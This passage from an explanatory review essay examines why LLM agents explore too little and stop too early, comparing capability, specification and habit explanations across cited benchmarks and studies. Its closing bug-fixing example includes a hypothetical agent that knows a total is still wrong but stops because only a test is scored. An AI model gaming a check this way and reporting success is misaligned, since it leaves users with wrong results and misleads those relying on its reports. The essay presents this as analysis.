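| Supplying an uncertainty estimate | Improvement, if the agent could not form one | Little change | Little change | A tool moved the agents of Akke and colleagues about halfway towards uncertainty-seeking algorithms; the model that Schmied and colleagues tested mostly ignored its own correct scores |
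| Changing the harness | Improvement, if the harness does the missing work | Little change | Improvement, if the harness forces another look | JafariRaviz and colleagues raised most scores by splitting the budget; Park and colleagues raised success from 63% to 93% by listing unvisited cells |
| Retraining the model | Improvement, if training teaches the skill | Improvement, if the new reward covers what was missing | Improvement, probably quickly | Ye and colleagues increased task success by also rewarding coverage; Sarch and colleagues reduced early stopping with forced retries |

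Retraining is the least useful way to distinguish the three diagnoses, because it could help under any of them. The most useful comparison is between asking the agent to explore and giving it an estimate. If the agent has a capability gap, the estimate should help and the request should not, while a habit of exploring too little should produce the reverse. GPT-4.1 did better on the map task both when Park and colleagues told it to explore and when they gave it a list of unvisited cells, so it probably had a habit of exploring too little and also trouble keeping track of where it had been.

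Stating the goal can also work as a cue to explore. If an agent explores more after reading "only your best result counts, and you have 40 queries left", it may have lacked that information, or the sentence may just have made it pause. Researchers could test this by comparing the sentence with one that gives no information about the scoring or the query budget, such as "take your time and look around".

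### The capability argument

The aim of a bandit experiment is hard to misunderstand. Zhang and colleagues told the language models to maximize their total reward, the same aim the human players had. Yet directed exploration stayed weak in the game with four machines whose payouts drifted, even in models that reasoned. JafariRaviz and colleagues went further and stated the number of remaining queries at every turn. If an agent is told its goal and how long it has, and still explores badly, it probably lacks the ability to explore better.

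Akke and colleagues attribute premature exploitation in the models that planned chemistry experiments to a competence gap. They argue that instructions and rewards should correct faulty intentions but not a lack of competence, and telling the models to explore had made little difference.

But hiding the list of past experiments brought exploration back, so the list may have been blocking an ability the models already had. Those agents still had their statistical tool, so a better test would remove both the list and the tool and show the model only summary statistics, such as how often it had tried each ligand and the average yield. If the search still broadened, that would support the view that the models already had the ability to explore.

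An agent whose ability to explore is blocked still has a capability gap in practice, because it can't explore under the conditions in which people use it. This gap is much easier to fix than a missing ability, though, because changing the layout of the prompt might be enough.

Instructions may also fail to help a model that has the competence. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) examines a system in which a model reads retrieved passages, writes a short reason and decides whether to stop searching. In 28 of 44 failures on questions of medium difficulty, the model wrote that the passages did not contain the answer and then chose to stop. Its assessment was already right, so a better estimate of its uncertainty would not have helped, but a harness that kept searching whenever the model reported a missing answer might have.

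Success with a tool shows that a model can use an uncertainty estimate, but not that it can form one. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a model that reads such estimates from its prompt and loses its competence without them. In an alternative version, the estimates are hidden during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn from experience which regions are exhausted and which are still uncertain. The paper reports that both versions reach the same decisions about what to try next. Where that holds, training can close the gap.

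### The specification argument

Outside the laboratory, people rarely say how much exploring is worth to them. Suppose an agent could ask a question or run a check that would reveal whether its current plan is wrong. Doing so pays when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the plan is wrong, L is the loss from going ahead with a wrong plan, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a traveller wants a better hotel than usual. If a wrong booking costs $100 to cancel and answering a question costs the traveller $1 worth of time, the assistant should ask, because the expected loss from not asking is $30. If the assistant is only suggesting hotels and a bad suggestion costs $2 worth of time, the expected loss is 60 cents, and asking isn't worth it.

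A request such as "find me a hotel in Birmingham" specifies none of these quantities. Some trials can also do more harm than pulling the wrong arm in a bandit task, which only loses a few points. Trying the wrong command on a live database can destroy a company's records, so an agent that explores less than UCB in such a setting may be behaving sensibly.

People also often want less exploration than a researcher might expect. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) describes models that treat a request as a complete statement of what the user wants and start work too early. But it also reports that Star-Gate, a model trained to ask questions, asked unnecessary ones even when the request was explicit and easy to answer. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common either fault is.

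Agents fail to ask for information even when they clearly need it, so vague requests cannot be the whole explanation. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed, obscured or contradicted three to five pieces of essential information in each of 300 coding and database tasks. The agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions aimed at one of these gaps. Without the colleague, the agents had to guess and almost never succeeded.

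With complete information, the four models solved between 67% and 91% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. When they had to ask for what was missing, they solved between 1% and 39%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, where it uncovered 61% of the gaps, while GPT-5.3-Codex uncovered 14%.

An agent must resolve every gap in a task to pass, which makes the drop look larger. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. Claude scored 39% on the database tasks, so missed gaps are enough to explain its score.

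Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agents lack judgment, not capability. The results when agents had complete information do rule out a lack of coding skill as the main cause. But noticing that a requirement is missing is also a skill, and some agents may lack it. In some failed runs, the agent was confidently wrong and didn't notice that anything was missing, which looks like a capability gap. In others, the agent recognised its uncertainty but still made the error, which looks more like a habit. A third pattern was asking many broad, poorly aimed questions. Only 26% of Claude's questions on the coding tasks addressed something that was actually missing.

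### Assistants that act on old preferences

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for a default habit. It studies assistants that remember what a user likes. In one conversation, a user who normally books three-star hotels says she might spend more on a reunion weekend but hasn't decided. The assistant can act on the old preference, ask an open question, check whether the preference still holds, offer several options, or explicitly update its view of what she prefers.

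The team classified preferences as established, uncertain or, when newer evidence had overtaken them, revised. In about 1,500 judgments, people chose which kind of reply they preferred in each situation, and the team counted any kind in the clearly preferred group as acceptable. The team then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on conversations written by language models in five languages.

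| | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer a reply that acts on the old preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Models mainly act on the old preference | 83% | 59% | 52% |
| Models choose an acceptable reply from four | 90.3% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| Models write an acceptable kind of reply | 83.1% | 36.9% | 47.9% |
| Models write an acceptable kind when told which to use | 96.4% | 93.1% | 94.0% |

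Acting on the old preference was the most frequent strategy in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and situation. It was right in eight of the 24, where the preference was established. It was wrong in the other 16, but was still the most frequent strategy in 15 of them. The exception was Claude Opus 4.7 with revised preferences, where the model asked an open question slightly more often than it acted on the old preference.

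The mistakes were systematic. With uncertain preferences, three of the five strategies are acceptable, so picking one at random would be right 60% of the time. The models were right 37% of the time, because they leaned so strongly towards the one strategy that most people did not want.

Dey and colleagues argue that the models recognise the right kind of reply but fail to produce it. The gap is smaller than it appears in the table, because two of the four replies on offer were acceptable, so guessing would score 50%. If the models either knew the answer or guessed, the 82.4% for uncertain preferences would mean they knew it about 65% of the time, which is still well above the 37% for producing it.

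Recognising a good reply also doesn't prove that a model could write one. In *DistressBench*, once models knew a criterion, they could usually pick out the reply that met it. But when they were given their own account of what their reply lacked, they met the criterion only 53.2% of the time. The last row of the table therefore matters because it shows that the assistants could write every kind of reply when told which one to use.

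The models couldn't reliably choose between the strategies. The team tried defining the strategies in the prompt, asking the model to reason first about how reliable the preference was, and giving worked examples, but nothing helped consistently. The examples raised the rate of acceptable replies by 4.7 points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for established ones, so the models seem to have become more cautious in general. Telling the models which preferences were established, uncertain or revised had almost no effect.

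Missing information about uncertainty therefore doesn't explain the behaviour. A default habit explains its direction, but cues did not selectively switch that habit off. By the test of adding a cue, the models have some capability gap in choosing a strategy, though they can carry out each strategy well.

The study judged replies by what people preferred to read, and did not measure whether asking led to better hotels or meals. It also scored each reply by its main strategy, though many replies acted on the old preference while adding a question or an alternative. Suggesting a three-star hotel and asking whether the user would like something better may be reasonable when a wrong suggestion does no harm. If a reply gets credit for any acceptable element, the score for uncertain preferences rises from 37% to 49%, which is still low.

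The preferences in the first row also show when users want less exploration. When a preference was already established, nine in ten choices were for a reply that simply acted on it. The team also counted it as an error when an assistant asked users for something they had already said.

### Does training reward short completions?

In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) suggest where such a habit might come from. They built copies of six shopping, travel, dining and housing websites and gave four agents 14 tasks, such as buying milk or booking a flight. Some instructions included a value, such as frugality, or a concrete preference, such as vegan food. The agents took the fewest steps when the instructions included neither.

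A short search is reasonable when any carton of milk will do, so the headphones task is better evidence of premature exploitation. Agents instructed to be frugal consistently took the first item with a discount badge, although comparable items without a badge cost less. Searches were also shorter with badges: on tasks with a stated value, GPT-4o took an average of 2.6 steps when the site showed badges and 5.9 when it did not. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so differences between the tasks may explain some of this gap, although the effect remained when the team controlled for the type of task.

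Longer searches were more likely to end in a choice that matched the stated value, but the relationship was weak. The team's test statistic implies that the match accounted for about 3% of the variation in the number of steps, not the 13% the paper gives.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues propose that common fine-tuning methods implicitly reward finishing in as few steps as possible. This is a conjecture, because they tested finished products and had no versions of the same models from before fine-tuning to compare them with.

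Other work offers only indirect support. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) addresses the problem that someone choosing immediately between a clarifying question and a direct answer sees nothing useful yet in the question. The paper's method has a simulated user respond to the question first, then compares the final answers. If a request has two equally common meanings, a direct answer satisfies half of the users, while a question followed by the right answer satisfies all of them, so the method favours the question. If both routes work equally well, it favours the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

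The training experiments give mixed evidence. Sarch and colleagues' initial reward included an explicit bonus for using fewer turns. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, rewarding success alone made one model stop exploring much sooner. But the agent that Zhai and colleagues trained on success kept its searches varied.

None of this shows that the fine-tuning of commercial models rewarded brevity. A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of the same model on the same tasks, reward only one for finishing early, and compare how many steps each takes on unfamiliar websites.

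### Specification at two levels

If the conjecture is right, the same agent has both a specification problem and a capability gap. The user's instruction and the reward used to train the model are separate specifications, and either can be flawed.

Suppose a training reward depends only on whether the first reply satisfies the user. A question rarely does, so training makes the model ask fewer questions and gives it little practice in choosing good ones. Later, a user writes a complete instruction that includes a request to check anything unclear. The model asks a vague question, learns little from the answer and goes ahead with its guess. The model now lacks the skill to follow the instruction, because the reward it was trained on was badly specified.

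Retraining experiments fit this account. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking questions that were relevant and sufficient to uncover the gaps. The model became better at asking and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between coding and database work. Dey and colleagues trained four open models with a reward for the quality of the final reply, which raised the share of acceptable replies from 48.0% to 55.5%. They then added a reward for bringing the strategy detected in the model's internal activity closer to what people prefer in that situation, which raised the share to 65.5%. These experiments show that training can supply the missing skill, but they don't show that earlier training had removed it.

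### One bug, several diagnoses

A coding example shows why the label matters. A user tells an agent, "The monthly sales total is wrong. Please fix it." The agent can run up to 50 commands. After six, it finds a rounding function that looks faulty, changes it, sees the only test pass and reports success. The real cause is a program that imports some sales twice.

Suppose the evidence so far gives rounding a 60% chance of being the cause, checking the import costs $1, and leaving the total wrong costs the user $100. Stopping without checking has an expected loss of $40, so the agent has exploited prematurely.

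- The user adds that the total will go into a tax return, and the agent checks the import without further advice. This was a specification problem, because the agent had not known how much an error would cost. The remedy is to state the stakes or have the agent ask about them.
- The agent knows the stakes but still stops at the rounding function. When the prompt tells it to name and test two other causes before editing anything, it finds the duplicates. This was a default habit. A harness could add that step to every task, and training could make it unnecessary.
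- The agent follows the same advice but names two more rounding functions, or suspects the import and cannot think of a test. It has a capability gap. An able programmer would look at the size of the error, since rounding usually shifts a total by pennies and duplicates shift it by whole sales. The agent needs a tool that traces where each sale came from, training in diagnosis, or a better model.
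- The agent sees that the total is still wrong but stops because the test passes and its score depends only on the test. This is reward hacking. Advice to search longer won't fix it and may lead the agent to other ways of passing. The test should compare the total with the original invoices.

Training that rewards passing tests in few commands could have produced any of these agents except the one that only needed to know the stakes. Better prompts and tools may help the current model, but a successor trained on the same reward would probably have the same fault.

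The wrong remedy can waste a lot of effort. An agent with a capability gap may spend its remaining 44 commands rereading the same file if the user just asks for more exploration. A more capable model still won't take the tax return into account unless someone mentions it. It therefore makes sense to start with the easiest changes and test them one at a time, on many bugs with several runs of each. A team that adds the stakes, the advice and the tracing tool at once may fix the total, but won't learn which of them the agent needed.
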